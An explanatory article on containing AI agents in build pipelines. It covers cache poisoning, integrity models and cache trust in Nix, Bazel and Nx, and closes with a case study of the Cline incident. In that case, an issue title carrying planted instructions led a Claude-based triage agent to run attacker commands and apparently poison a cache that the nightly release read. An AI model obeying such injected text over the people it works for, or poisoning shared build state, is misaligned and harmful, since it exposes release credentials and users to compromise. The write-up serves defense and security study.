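# Containing AI agents when sandboxes share caches and state with privileged processes

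## What does a sandbox confine, and what does it leave shared?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell or a file editor, with limited human direction. Software teams now run agents inside the automated systems that test, build and release their code, where the agents sort bug reports, update documentation and propose fixes. An agent can make mistakes, and strangers can influence what it does, so a careful team runs it in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions it can reach while it runs. The sandbox does not, on its own, control what later happens to the files the agent leaves behind, and some of those files can end up on a machine authorized to publish software to all of the project's users.

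### Two jobs in one repository

The terms here come from GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting platform GitHub. A team defines a workflow, an automated sequence of jobs, in a file stored with its code. A trigger is an event that starts the workflow, such as a proposed change, a new issue (a public bug report or request), or a scheduled time. Each job executes on a runner, a machine that is usually temporary. GitHub gives labelling new issues as an example of a good use for workflows, and it is an obvious task to give an agent.

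A repository (a project's stored code and its history) might have two automated jobs. In the first, whenever anyone opens an issue, an agent reads it, looks through the code, perhaps installs the outside packages the code needs so it can reproduce the bug, and attaches a label. This job cannot publish anything. The second job builds the newest code every night and publishes it as a release. It holds a secret, the credential required to publish a new version to a package registry. This makes it a privileged process, meaning that it has a right the agent lacks.

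The agent in this repository reads text from anyone with an account, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an agent follows text it reads as if it were an instruction. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the company's design for running agents in workflows, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The post explains that everything in an ordinary job shares one trust domain, and that credentials sit in settings and files that every process on the machine can see. An agent running in the same job as a secret can therefore leak it, so the team in the example has sensibly put the secret in a different job.

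### Separate machines, one cache

The two jobs are well separated at the machine level. GitHub provides a new virtual machine for each of its hosted runners, except single-CPU runners, which are containers on a shared machine. On a standard runner, the nightly job starts on a machine the agent has never used, with none of the programs the agent installed or the processes it started.

But both jobs need the same packages, and downloading them each time is slow. So the team uses a cache, which stores the results of earlier work for later jobs to reuse. The workflow specifies a path (which files to save) and a key (the label the service uses to store and look up an entry). Teams often compute the key from the file that lists the project's dependencies, so two jobs that work on the same code can unintentionally end up with the same key.

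According to GitHub's documentation page *Dependency caching*, cache sharing depends on a run's branch or tag, not on which workflow or job is running. (A branch is a line of development within a repository, and the default branch is the main one.) Issue-triggered and scheduled runs both use the default branch, so they share the same cache store.

Suppose a stranger opens an issue whose text misleads the agent. Without leaving its sandbox or exceeding its intended access, the agent changes some of the package files that its job will save. When the job ends, the platform stores those files as a cache entry. That night the release job starts on its clean machine, finds an entry under its key, restores the files and runs them as part of the build, where they can reach the publishing credential. This is cache poisoning, which means placing false content in a cache so that another process uses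 it as if it were genuine. The cache itself does nothing to prevent this, and GitHub's *cache action usage* warns that its contents are "not signed or verified". *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes the same arrangement at the coding tool Cline, whose issue-sorting agent lacked the publishing secrets but shared a cache with the nightly release.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced on June 26 that runs that outsiders can trigger can now read the default-branch cache but not write to it. Before the change, every run had permission to do both. The two jobs in the example therefore show how GitHub worked before the change, but they still describe any build system in which a less trusted job can write what a more trusted one reads.

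### Execution isolation and data-flow isolation

The example separates two properties that the word "sandboxed" tends to conflate. Execution isolation limits a running process's access to memory, files, the network, and credentials. Data-flow isolation limits whose output a privileged process will accept. The team has plenty of execution isolation but no data-flow isolation between the agent and the release.

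A release job can also have data-flow isolation without execution isolation. If it refused all cached files but ran on the same machine as the agent, it would have a strict rule about its inputs, but the agent might still read its credential. A team therefore has to check for the two properties in different places. For execution isolation, it examines the agent's machine. For data-flow isolation, it lists everything the release job reads, including things nobody thinks of as input, and works out who could have written each one.

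GitHub's design for agentic workflows is meant both to isolate the agent's execution and to control what passes to later stages. For execution isolation, the agent runs in its own container behind a firewall, and separate trusted containers hold the credentials for the language model and outside tools. A compiler also splits the workflow into stages and fixes which artifacts each stage emits and which later stages may consume them. (An artifact is a file or package that a build produces and hands to a later job or to users.) While the agent runs, it can only queue its proposed changes to the repository. After it exits, the queued changes must pass every deterministic check before they move on. These checks drop kinds of change that the workflow's author did not allow, enforce limits such as three proposed changes per run, and clean the content.

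A cache lacks that sort of handover. GitHub recommends artifacts for results that one job passes to another, and caches for files that seldom change and that a job could download or generate again. Teams therefore tend to think of a cache as just a way to save time, but it can also change what a build produces if a process writes tampered files to it.

### Why teams share caches at all

Projects share caches to save time and money. Without a cache, every job on a fresh machine reinstalls the same packages, so developers wait longer for test results and the project pays for more computing. *How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* (Hasan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 repositories that use GitHub Actions and found that 266 (28%) had turned on caching at some point. Those projects were more active and more popular than the rest. Within them, 37% of build jobs and about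 23% of release jobs (76 of 332) used a cache.

In that sample, roughly three quarters of the caching steps in build and test jobs were explicit, meaning that a developer had written out what to store and under which key. In release jobs, 59% came through the standard setup steps for programming languages, which offer caching as an option. Recent versions of the setup step for Go turn it on by default. Developers also changed caching settings less often in release jobs, with a median of about 62 days between changes, compared with 4 in build jobs. A release job may well read from a shared cache without anyone on the team having thought much about it.

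Caching often doesn't make builds faster. Ghaleb, da Costa and Zou (2026), in *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching*, studied 513,384 builds from 1,279 projects on Travis CI, an older automation service, and modelled build times before and after each project adopted caching. A third of the adopters got substantially faster builds. The other two thirds saw no reduction, and most of those had not kept their cache settings up to date. The study also found stale files in the caches of 27% of projects, and users commonly complained to the service's support team about corrupted or outdated entries. The data stop in August 2016 and cover only Ruby and Java projects, so the exact shares may not carry over to GitHub today. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a nightly job nobody is waiting for must have a cache. The case for caching is much better for tests that run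 on every proposed change, and a team can keep the cache there while dropping it from the release.

### Lampson's problem: information leaking out

The founding text on confining untrusted programs, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), deals with a different danger from the one considered here. Lampson describes a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else wrote. Even if the system blocks all unauthorized access, the service can fail to do its job properly or leak the data to the service's owner. Lampson sets aside the first problem because it has no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and the customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence. A leak usually leaves no trace, and Lampson calls the problem of preventing one the confinement problem.

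Leaks are hard to stop. The service might write to a file that its owner can open, encode a few bits in the bill it issues, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can time the effect. Lampson sorts these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson considers it quite impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. The workable rule lets a confined program call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined.

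A build cache fits Lampson's description of a storage channel rather exactly: one program writes to it and an unconfined program reads it, possibly much later. A fully confined agent would therefore be unable to write to the cache. But a team that asks Lampson's question about the two-job repository, whether anything confidential can get out, will be falsely reassured. The issue is public and the agent's job holds no publishing secret, so the agent has little to leak. The team also can't rely on noticing bad work, because a package built from poisoned files can behave normally in every test.

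The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguishes confinement from complete isolation, a division into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. Complete isolation would protect the release job, but it would also make the agent useless, since even a label on an issue is a flow of information. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is closer to the cache problem. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives it as advice not to share system mechanisms unless absolutely necessary, since they may open unintended paths for communication "or means of interference", the latter being the risk that applies to the cache.

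### Biba's rule: a trusted process must not read less trusted data

Kenneth Biba addressed interference directly in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security had until then dealt with who may see information, and Biba asked who may change it. He called any improper change to a system's behavior sabotage. It is direct when one program overwrites another's data, and indirect when a program uses data or code that a malicious program prepared. Biba compared the direct kind to an assault with a knife and the indirect kind to poison secretly placed in food. A system can stop direct sabotage by checking only the program and the file it is trying to change, but to stop indirect sabotage it must know, each time a program reads something, where that thing originally came from and who or what has handled it since.

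The formal model has subjects, which are running programs, and objects, which are stores of data. Each has an integrity level, written il. What people now call Biba's rule is the report's strict integrity policy, and two of its conditions matter here:

- A subject s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- A subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

Programs may read only from their own level or above, and write only to their own level or below. Running a file counts as reading it, which matters for a job that runs the files it restores. Biba proves that under these rules information can never move to a higher level. Each program in a chain of reads and writes reads from an object at or above its own level and writes to an object at or below that level, so the last object in the chain cannot rank higher than the first.

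In the repository, the agent's job has level L, the release job has a higher level H, and c is the cache entry. If the agent may write c, then il(c) ≤ L. If the release job may read c, then H ≤ il(c). Together these give H ≤ L, which is a contradiction, so no label for c permits both accesses. Either one access must be removed, or the two jobs must deserve the same level of trust.

Recent work on language-model agents applies Biba's integrity model to what an agent reads. In the kind of system that *SPA* (2026) describes, an agent's context carries a label that combines the labels of everything the agent has seen, and low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs. An agent that has just read an issue written by a stranger therefore has about the same integrity level as the stranger.

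In the cache problem, the agent's job writes to a store that it has permission to write, and the release job reads the same store, which it has permission to read. Each permission looks harmless to whoever grants it, but together they break Biba's rule. This differs from a sandbox escape, in which a program breaks through a boundary that should have held and the repair is a stronger boundary. A better virtual machine would not fix the cache problem, because both jobs are doing what they are permitted to do.

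The strict policy, one of several remedies in MITRE's report, puts many objects out of a trusted program's reach. GitHub's June 2026 change enforces the policy's restriction on writing for runs that outsiders can trigger. Under Biba's alternative, the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. A release job that restored the agent's files could therefore no longer publish. Biba found this awkward in practice, because a program can lock itself out of its own work and has to start over to recover. For a nightly job on a disposable machine, starting over without the cache seems a minor inconvenience.

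The report's ring policy is the loosest. It still bans writing upward, but it lets a trusted program read from any level and makes that program responsible for validating what it reads. GitHub similarly tells users in its documentation to treat restored files as untrusted input. But a typical build restores its packages and runs them immediately, so under this policy the safety of the release depends entirely on a check that the job may not include.

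## When is it safe to use a cache entry that someone else wrote?

To validate the files it restores, a release job needs something to compare them with. The cache key is usually unsuitable because it is normally a hash of the build's inputs, not of the files the build produced.

### What a cache key identifies

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. Finding two different pieces of data with the same hash should be practically impossible. A build cache uses these strings as labels. If D is everything that a build step declares as its input, the cache is a table that leads from a key to an output:

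k = H(D) → o

Let o be whatever an earlier job stored under k, and let f be the build step, so the entry is correct if o = f(D). A later job that has D can compute k almost instantly, but it can't tell from k whether o = f(D). It would have to run f to find out, and running f is the work the team wanted to avoid.

In the repository where an agent labels issues and a nightly job publishes releases, D might be the lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package the project uses. Suppose there are two versions of the folder of installed packages. One is genuine, and in the other somebody has changed a single file. (The hashes below are invented and shortened.)

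| | Genuine folder | Altered folder |
|---|---|---|
| Cache key, H(lockfile) | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Content hash, H(folder) | 52ab | e09d |

The release job hashes its lockfile, gets 7c1e and requests the entry with that key. The cache service returns whichever folder it holds. An altered folder has the same key as an unaltered one, because the job that stored it used the same lockfile as the other jobs. The two folders' content hashes would differ, but the release job doesn't compute a content hash and has no record of which one is correct.

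### Storing files under their own hash

A content-addressed store labels each file with a hash of its contents, so the address of file o is a = H(o). A reader asks for a, hashes what it receives, and throws the file away if the hash isn't a. This catches substitution, whether an attacker or a failing disk caused it, so nobody can pass off the altered folder as 52ab. It doesn't matter who wrote the entry, because two different files in practice never share an address.

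The store can still validly hold the altered folder under e09d, so the reader has to learn from somewhere else that the right hash to request is 52ab. Somebody has to supply a second table that maps H(D) to H(o), and a false line in that table does the same damage as a false entry in an ordinary cache. Content addressing still helps, because the team has to protect a short list of hashes instead of gigabytes of files.

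The list of expected hashes can sometimes be stored with the source code. Nix is a package manager that builds software from written descriptions, and its *Content-addressing derivation outputs* covers descriptions that specify the expected hash in advance. People mainly use this for downloads. Nix fetches the file, hashes it and fails the build step if the hash is wrong, so the file can come from any server. Nix gives these steps network access, which it denies to ordinary builds, on the grounds that a step with a fixed output can influence later steps only through that output.

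When a fetched file fails a check, Nix currently keeps it in the store as a valid object but doesn't record it as the output of the step that fetched it. This is reasonable, because a wrong file in a content-addressed store does no harm until something uses it as the result of a particular step.

This method works for downloads because their hashes are available beforehand. Nobody knows the hash of a newly compiled program until someone has compiled it, so anyone reusing a compiled program still has to decide whose table to trust.

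### Bazel's action cache and content store

Bazel, an open-source build tool, stores the two tables separately. It divides a build into actions, which are small steps such as compiling one file. Each action declares its input files, command line, environment variables and output names. According to Bazel's documentation, a team's shared remote cache consists of an action cache and a content-addressable store. The action cache maps the hash of an action to a description of its result, which includes the content hashes of the output files. The content-addressable store holds the files. When Bazel needs a result, it hashes the action, looks up the description and fetches the files by their hashes.

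The blog post *Bazel remote caching* explains what an attacker could do with write access to each part of the cache. They could do very little in the content store, because a properly configured server rejects any upload whose address doesn't match its content, and Bazel checks every file again when it downloads it. The action cache allows no such check, because its key is a hash of the request and its value is only the writer's claim about the result. Someone who can write there can point an ordinary request at a harmful file, and that file will pass every hash check.

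The post therefore recommends making the action cache read-only for the machines that use it, while keeping the content store writable. Some process must still fill the action cache, so the team has to run its builds on a remote execution service, which carries out each action and writes the result itself. Developers who build on their own machines and want to share results directly need write access to the action cache.

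Bazel's documentation suggests an easier compromise, in which a team might let only its automation system write to the cache while everyone else can only read from it. This protects the cache from a careless developer or a compromised laptop, but much less from an agent, because the agent's job usually runs on the automation system too. To restrict the agent, the team would have to set write access for each job rather than for the automation system as a whole.

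Cleaning up after a false entry is also hard. The remote cache stores outputs as names and hashes, with no way to tell which build produced them, so a team can't identify and delete everything that the suspect job wrote. The documentation suggests deleting either old outputs or the whole cache.

### Three grounds for trust

A process can have three kinds of reason for accepting a cache entry it did not produce: only trusted parties could have written the entry, a trusted party signed it, or the process can recompute the result itself.

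Restricting who can write is the simplest approach, and it amounts to Biba's ban on writing upward. The reader does nothing and relies on the store to reject other writers. But the guarantee is only as good as the least trustworthy permitted writer, and it can change without any change to the reader. If a team adds an issue-sorting agent to a repository and gives its job ordinary cache access, the release job's cache becomes less trustworthy even though the release workflow hasn't changed.

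Because a signature travels with the entry, the reader can fetch entries from a public server without trusting the store, but must still trust whoever holds the signing key. In the NixOS forum thread *What's the threat model for 'nix store sign'?*, a participant wants to let an automated build process sign its output without giving it any wider powers. The answer is that anyone who can sign a stored path in effect becomes a trusted user on every machine that accepts the key. The same applies to a service that automatically signs whatever a job uploads. If the agent's job can get its files signed, they may be poisoned even though the signature is genuine.

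Users can check a cache entry without trusting its writer by recomputing it. For a content-addressed file, this means hashing the file, which takes little compute. For an entry in a table that maps build inputs to outputs, it means repeating the build. Nix's *Build Trace* describes such a table, which is still an experimental feature, and says that in general the only way to audit an entry is to repeat the build from scratch. Even a different result doesn't prove that the entry was false, because some builds produce slightly different output each time, for example by writing the current time into a file. The manual therefore treats trusting somebody else's table as a policy choice, and entries typically carry signatures to let users make that choice.

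Independent rebuilding is meant to avoid this by spreading the work across many machines. Tweag (2020) announced Trustix, which collects the output hashes that many build machines report for the same inputs and lets each user set a rule for which results to accept. If a package fails the rule, Trustix hides it, and Nix builds it from source. For a single nightly release, though, the obvious way to recompute is to turn off the cache.

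A job must decide whether to trust a cache entry before opening it, whatever the grounds for that trust, because unpacking a file is already a risk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-71476* (2026), an advisory from August, describes a flaw in the self-hosted remote cache of the build tool Nx. The software that unpacked downloaded entries did not restrict where the files went. A malicious cache server, or someone able to interfere with the connection, could therefore place files elsewhere on the job's machine and eventually run code there. Inspecting an entry after unpacking it would have been too late to prevent this.

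### How Nix lets strangers share a store

In *Secure Sharing Between Untrusted Users in a Transparent Source/Binary Deployment Model*, Dolstra (2005) asked how people who don't trust one another could share installed software on one machine. Dolstra had student servers and hosting companies in mind, but an AI agent is in much the same position as a less trusted user who writes data that a more trusted user will read.

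Nix's original design keeps each piece of software in a shared store, under a name that contains a hash of its inputs, including its source code, compiler and libraries. A user can build the software or download a built copy from a server, and Nix treats the results as interchangeable. Say Alice installs the Firefox browser from a server that, unknown to her, supplies a tampered copy. Bob, who uses an honest server, then asks for the same version of Firefox. Nix computes the same name, finds it already in the store, and gives Bob Alice's copy. Accepting a server's copy means accepting the claim that it is the output of a certain build, and Dolstra writes that "we have no way to verify such a claim". Sharing is safe under this design only if every user trusts the same servers.

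Local builds were the easier half of the problem. Dolstra takes away users' right to write to the store and has a server process build on their behalf. The server runs each build under a special account that no other simultaneous build uses, so one build can't overwrite another's output. When a build finishes, the server kills any processes left over from it, takes ownership of the files and removes permission to change them. It must kill the processes first because, on Unix, a process that already has a file open can keep writing to it after the file changes owner.

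With these precautions, anyone may request any build, and the output is what the build description actually produces. If Bob trusts the description, he can trust the result, even if Alice requested it. Bazel's remote execution similarly lets an untrusted party choose what to build, while a trusted process runs the build and writes the result to the cache. An agent could therefore still fill a cache with useful results without permission to write entries itself.

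For downloads, Dolstra proposes a bigger change, which is to name everything in the store by its content and keep a separate table for each user of which outputs that user accepts for which builds. Alice's tampered Firefox then has a different name from Bob's untampered copy, and Bob's table points only to his copy. If Alice and Bob download identical files, the store keeps a single copy.

Naming a folder after a hash of its content is circular, because programs often contain the name of the folder they live in. Dolstra gets around this by building under a random temporary name, replacing that name with zeros wherever it occurs, computing the hash, and then writing the final name into the files. In a test on 86 components, including Firefox, the resulting applications all worked, although an earlier paper by Dolstra and colleagues had predicted that editing finished programs this way would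 generally fail.

The design loses some sharing. Two legitimate builds that differ only in a timestamp get different names, so the store keeps both. A program can also depend on two slightly different copies of the same library, which Nix must fix with further rewriting. To recover some sharing, Dolstra lets each user list other users whose results they accept, such as the administrator.

Nix today is more conservative than that. According to Nix's *Multi-User Mode*, a privileged background process owns the store and runs builds under separate accounts, as Dolstra proposed. Any user can build what they like, but only the administrator and a list of trusted users can choose arbitrary servers to download finished copies from. Nix still names most items in the store by a hash of their inputs, and it accepts such items from elsewhere only if they are signed with a trusted key. The general form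 of content addressing, where nobody states the hash in advance, remains experimental more than twenty years after the paper.

Nix applies a rule close to the three grounds above when it checks its own store. According to the manual page that Ubuntu distributes, an item counts as trusted if it has a trusted signature, is content-addressed, or was built locally. For a content-addressed item, "trusted" means only that the item matches its name, and a user still needs some reason to want that name rather than another.

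### The 2025 vulnerability in bucket caches

Many teams keep a shared build cache in a bucket, which is storage rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon. In June 2025 the company behind Nx publicized a critical vulnerability in these caches. The company had a commercial interest in doing so, because it sells a competing hosted cache, Nx Cloud.

In *CVE-2025-36852*, published on Nx's blog, Savkin (2025) attributes the vulnerability to a "first to cache wins" rule. The first branch to upload a result for a given state of the source files supplies that result to every other branch with the same files, including for production builds. Anyone who can open a pull request (a proposed code change) can trigger a build before a maintainer reviews the change. If that build stores a harmful result first, later builds on the main branch will reuse it. The contributor doesn't need direct access to the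 cache's storage bucket, because the build system uploads the result.

Encryption and checksums don't help, because the system applies them after the build has produced the artifact. A harmful artifact therefore gets a valid checksum and travels through the same protected channel as a good one. In the earlier notation, the entry is false even though its key k is right, because the process that produced o was not f. The team has to stop the unreviewed build from writing to the shared cache, or make the production build create its own artifacts.

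The public vulnerability record supports this description, but it is hardly an independent check. According to GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-36852* (2025), the software company HeroDevs assigned the number, and the only reference is a page on one of Nx's own sites. All seven products listed are for use with Nx. Four come from Nx itself and three from a developer named Niklas Portmann.

Savkin makes the much broader claim that the flaw affects most self-hosted caches across many build systems, including those for Java. The record's summary refers to "common build systems", but it lists no product outside the Nx family. The broader claim is plausible, because any cache that both reviewed and unreviewed branches can write to has the same weakness. Bazel's advice to be careful about who can write to a cache is consistent with this. Neither Savkin nor the record gives the number of teams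 that run their caches this way.

The severity score of 9.4 out of 10 also comes from HeroDevs. HeroDevs rated the attack as automatable, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it as not automatable. CISA recorded no exploitation, but it did so less than an hour after the record appeared, so its entry is poor evidence about the months that followed. The US National Vulnerability Database had not yet done its own analysis when GCVE copied its entry. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2025-36852* (2025), an entry in another public database, still listed the original score.

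Nx's claim that its paid service is unaffected also needs some care. The list of affected products contains only Nx plugins, so Nx Cloud's absence from it doesn't show that the service is safe. The design Savkin describes does address the problem. Only protected branches, which accept only reviewed changes, can write to the shared cache. Other branches can read it but write only to their own caches. Savkin first tells Nx Cloud customers that they need to do nothing, but later in the same post advises them to review their settings, adding that the defaults should be fine, so the protection evidently depends on configuration.

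Sorting writers by branch also wouldn't separate the agent from the release in the two-job repository, because both jobs use the default branch. The team has to withhold cache write access from the agent's job specifically.

### Keys that leave out an input

In the bucket vulnerability, a build doesn't do what it should. But a build that runs exactly as written can also store a misleading entry if it reads something its key doesn't cover. Let U be the inputs that the build uses but doesn't declare. The output is then f(D, U), but the key is still H(D), so two builds with the same D and different U can produce different outputs under one key.

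VirtusLab's *How Remote Cache Keys Work*, a chapter of a book on Bazel, describes a code generator that declares its template and arguments but also reads an undeclared file on the machine that specifies the company's region. When an office in one region stores its result, an office in another gets a cache hit with the wrong region in it, even though every hash is correct. Bazel's documentation describes a similar problem with tools installed outside the project's folder. If two developers have different compilers there, Bazel can compute the same key for both and wrongly share their results.

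Nx treats an incomplete cache key as a security problem as well. Hsu's *Can You Trust Your Build Cache?* describes a shop application whose key covers its source code and build settings, but not the shared folder from which those settings load a plugin. Editing the plugin changes the finished application but not the key. An unreviewed branch could therefore store an altered application that the main branch later reuses, even though nobody has changed any files on the main branch.

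Hsu reports that Nx tested several widely used open-source repositories with their real build tools, and that in many cases editing a file that ended up in the output did not change the cache key. The post doesn't name the repositories or give a number, and the 2025 vulnerability record can't confirm the finding because it is about who writes first. Nx's report is therefore the only evidence here of how common the mistake is. There is little reason to doubt that it happens, because Bazel documents it in its own tool and Hsu counts Nx among the affected products, along with its rival Turborepo.

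A cache key that omits an input file also does damage without an attacker. If a developer changes that file, the cache returns the old result, and the developer may spend hours looking for a bug in correct code.

Signing doesn't help here because, as Hsu points out, a signature proves who produced the bytes, and the problem is that the key fails to describe them. Strictly limiting who can write to the cache helps only partly, since a trusted builder can store a misleading entry in good faith. The proper fix is to make undeclared inputs unavailable, so that a build that needs one fails visibly. Nix partly does this by giving each component a path that contains a hash, which compilers and similar tools won't find unless the build declares the component. Nx sells a version of this in Nx Cloud, which compares the files each task reads and writes with the ones it declared, and in strict mode fails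 any task that uses undeclared files. This is execution isolation again, but its purpose here is to make the cache key accurately reflect what the build used.

Some of Hsu's advice requires no purchases. Teams can look for inputs that keys commonly omit, such as shared settings files, environment files and generated code. They can also keep cache credentials away from jobs that handle untrusted code. Hsu also recommends building releases from a clean copy of the source with cache reading switched off. This deals with both false entries and incomplete keys, because the release job runs f itself on the files it has. It also meets a level 3 requirement of SLSA, a framework for build security, that a build's output be the same with or without the cache.

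## How did an issue-triage agent expose Cline's release credentials?

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent of the same name, built its production releases without reading from a cache. The job that built its nightly releases, which give users an early version of the newest code, did read from a cache and held credentials that could also publish production versions. In December 2025, the company added an issue-triage agent whose job could write to the same cache. Less than two months later, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline.

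Developers run Cline as an extension to their code editor or as a program in a terminal. The company distributes the extension through the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, a registry for related editors, and the terminal program through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Cline has reported more than five million installations across editors.

### An agent that any stranger could start

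On December 21, 2025, Cline set up a workflow that started an agent based on Anthropic's Claude each time someone opened an issue. The agent was supposed to analyze the issue and write a first response, to save the maintainers work. According to Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, and the workflow put the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. The workflow also gave the agent a shell and tools for editing files and fetching web pages.

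Cline's agent read text written by strangers and had access to a shell, so an attacker could use a well-chosen issue title to run programs on Cline's runner. Removing either capability would have reduced the risk, because an agent that can only attach labels can't do much with a malicious instruction, and one that reads only the maintainers' own text will seldom encounter one.

Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository and paid for the model's use with a personal account. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted instruction in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. A later model might refuse more often, but an attacker can open as many issues as they like, so even a fairly low success rate would be a problem.

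None of the individual techniques was new, as Khan points out. The agent made them easier to use, because an outsider could run programs inside Cline's build system just by writing an issue title. Previously, an outsider usually had to contribute code or take over a maintainer's account to do this to a project.

### What the restricted token protected

GitHub gives each job a token that determines what the job may do to the repository. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the agent's token could read the repository and write to issues. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore have used the token to tamper with issues, but not to change the source code or workflow files. None of the accounts of the incident reports an unauthorized change to Cline's source code.

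The agent's job also held none of the publishing credentials. Khan found that it could directly access only one secret, the key Cline used to pay for Claude. An attacker with that key could have run up a bill, but this would not have endangered Cline's users.

The token's limits did not restrict writes to the cache. A reviewer who looked only at this job might therefore have missed this route to the release credentials and reasonably judged that the worst outcome was some vandalized issues and a large invoice.

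### A cache in common with the nightly release

Like the two jobs in the example repository at the start, the agent's workflow and the nightly release workflow shared a cache, because both ran on the default branch. The nightly workflow restored folders of installed packages from that cache, using keys computed from the project's lockfiles. It then published the release on the same machine, with the credentials available there.

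Khan and Cline both concluded that an attacker who controlled the agent's job could have planted false cache entries for the nightly release to restore, even though GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing entry and the agent's token did not have permission to delete one. The attacker's files would then have run alongside the publishing credentials.

Cline did not isolate the release from data produced by the agent's job. It could have protected the credentials without changing the agent by having the nightly workflow install its packages from scratch.

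### Nightly credentials that could publish production releases

A team might accept more risk in a nightly release than in a production one, since fewer people install it and those who do expect some trouble. Cline's production workflow was better protected than its nightly one. It read nothing from the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. In a reply to Khan on February 10, the company said the approval requirement had helped reduce its exposure.

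But the approval requirement applied to Cline's workflow, and the registries knew nothing about it. Anyone with a valid credential could publish from their own computer and skip the workflow altogether. The nightly credentials were valid for production at all three registries:

| Registry | What a credential is tied to | Why the nightly credential also worked for production |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code Marketplace | The publisher | One publisher owned both the nightly and the production extension |
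| OpenVSX | The publisher | The same |
| npm | The package | Nightly and production versions were releases of one package |

A second token for nightly releases would not have helped, because any token for the same publisher would have had the same power at the two extension registries, as would any publishing token for the same package at npm. Khan advised publishing nightly versions under a different publisher identity and package name, with credentials that work only for those. In Biba's terms, the nightly job had the same integrity level as the production job because it could do the same damage, so the team had to protect its inputs equally well.

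### Thirty-nine days from report to repair

Khan sent Cline a report on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private vulnerability reporting channel and by email. Khan then wrote to a Cline developer on January 8, to the chief executive on January 18 and to the company again on February 7, but received only a ticket number in response.

Someone else had found the flaw by then. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructed part of the story from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. On January 28 (UTC), an unknown account copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later, it opened an issue in the real repository with an instruction for the agent in the title. About five minutes after that, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed several more test issues over the next few days. Khan has denied running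 the account.

Researchers who publish an unfixed flaw put pressure on the company, but they may also give the flaw to attackers, and Bargury began by asking whether that had happened here. Khan's article can't have been the source, because it came out twelve days after the issue. But Khan's test mirror was public, and from January 2 anyone could read the test instructions in its issues. Bargury thinks the account's owner probably found them there, and says that the issue's title copied Khan's wording.

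That is plausible, though Khan notes that the security company Aikido had already publicly described this type of mistake, so the other person might have found Cline's agent independently. Either way, Cline had received Khan's report almost four weeks before the issue appeared. Once the company acted, it removed the agent in half an hour.

Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly release workflows for both the extension and npm began to fail. Khan had been checking the public logs for signs of an attack. In the failed runs, a routine clean-up step stopped abruptly without printing anything, which in Khan's experience almost never happens for innocent reasons. One restored cache entry also seems to have lacked packages it should have contained. Khan concluded that somebody had poisoned the cache, probably through the agent, but could not tell who had done it or whether they had obtained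 any credentials.

### The wrong token

Khan published the findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. The same day, it also removed caching from the publishing workflows that handle release credentials and started replacing those credentials.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension registries, but at npm, somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. To check their work, staff looked at npm's page of tokens for the whole organization. It showed no active tokens, but the exposed token was not listed on that page. Testing whether npm rejected the old token would have been a better check, because it doesn't depend on a list being complete.

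On February 10, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have Cline's npm and OpenVSX credentials and said they still worked. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing credential and that any earlier tokens were no longer valid.

By then Cline had also audited all the releases from December 21 to February 9. Each version of the extension matched a tagged release in its repository, and all 41 npm versions matched the source code, so Cline told Khan that users did not need to do anything. The audit was good evidence that nobody had yet used a stolen credential to publish, but it could not show whether somebody still had one that worked.

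At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the terminal program. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a database copy of the official advisory, says that only one file differed from the legitimate 2.2.3. That file now contained a script that ran during installation and installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent.

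Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release had come from an ordinary user account rather than Cline's automated workflow, and it lacked the signed provenance of earlier releases. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 that morning, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the right token. The bad version had been current for about eight hours. Cline then wrote to Khan that the warning about the credentials had been correct and that it should have investigated more carefully.

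### About 4,000 downloads

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats another site's headline, which presents these downloads as compromised machines. The number of downloads is not the number of machines, because an automated build system may download a package again for every job, and security scanners download packages without installing them.

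The number is about normal for a night and morning. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads of the package for the 30 days up to February 17, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The bad release apparently reached the program's usual audience at the usual rate, but it is unclear how many people that was. Some of them certainly installed it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

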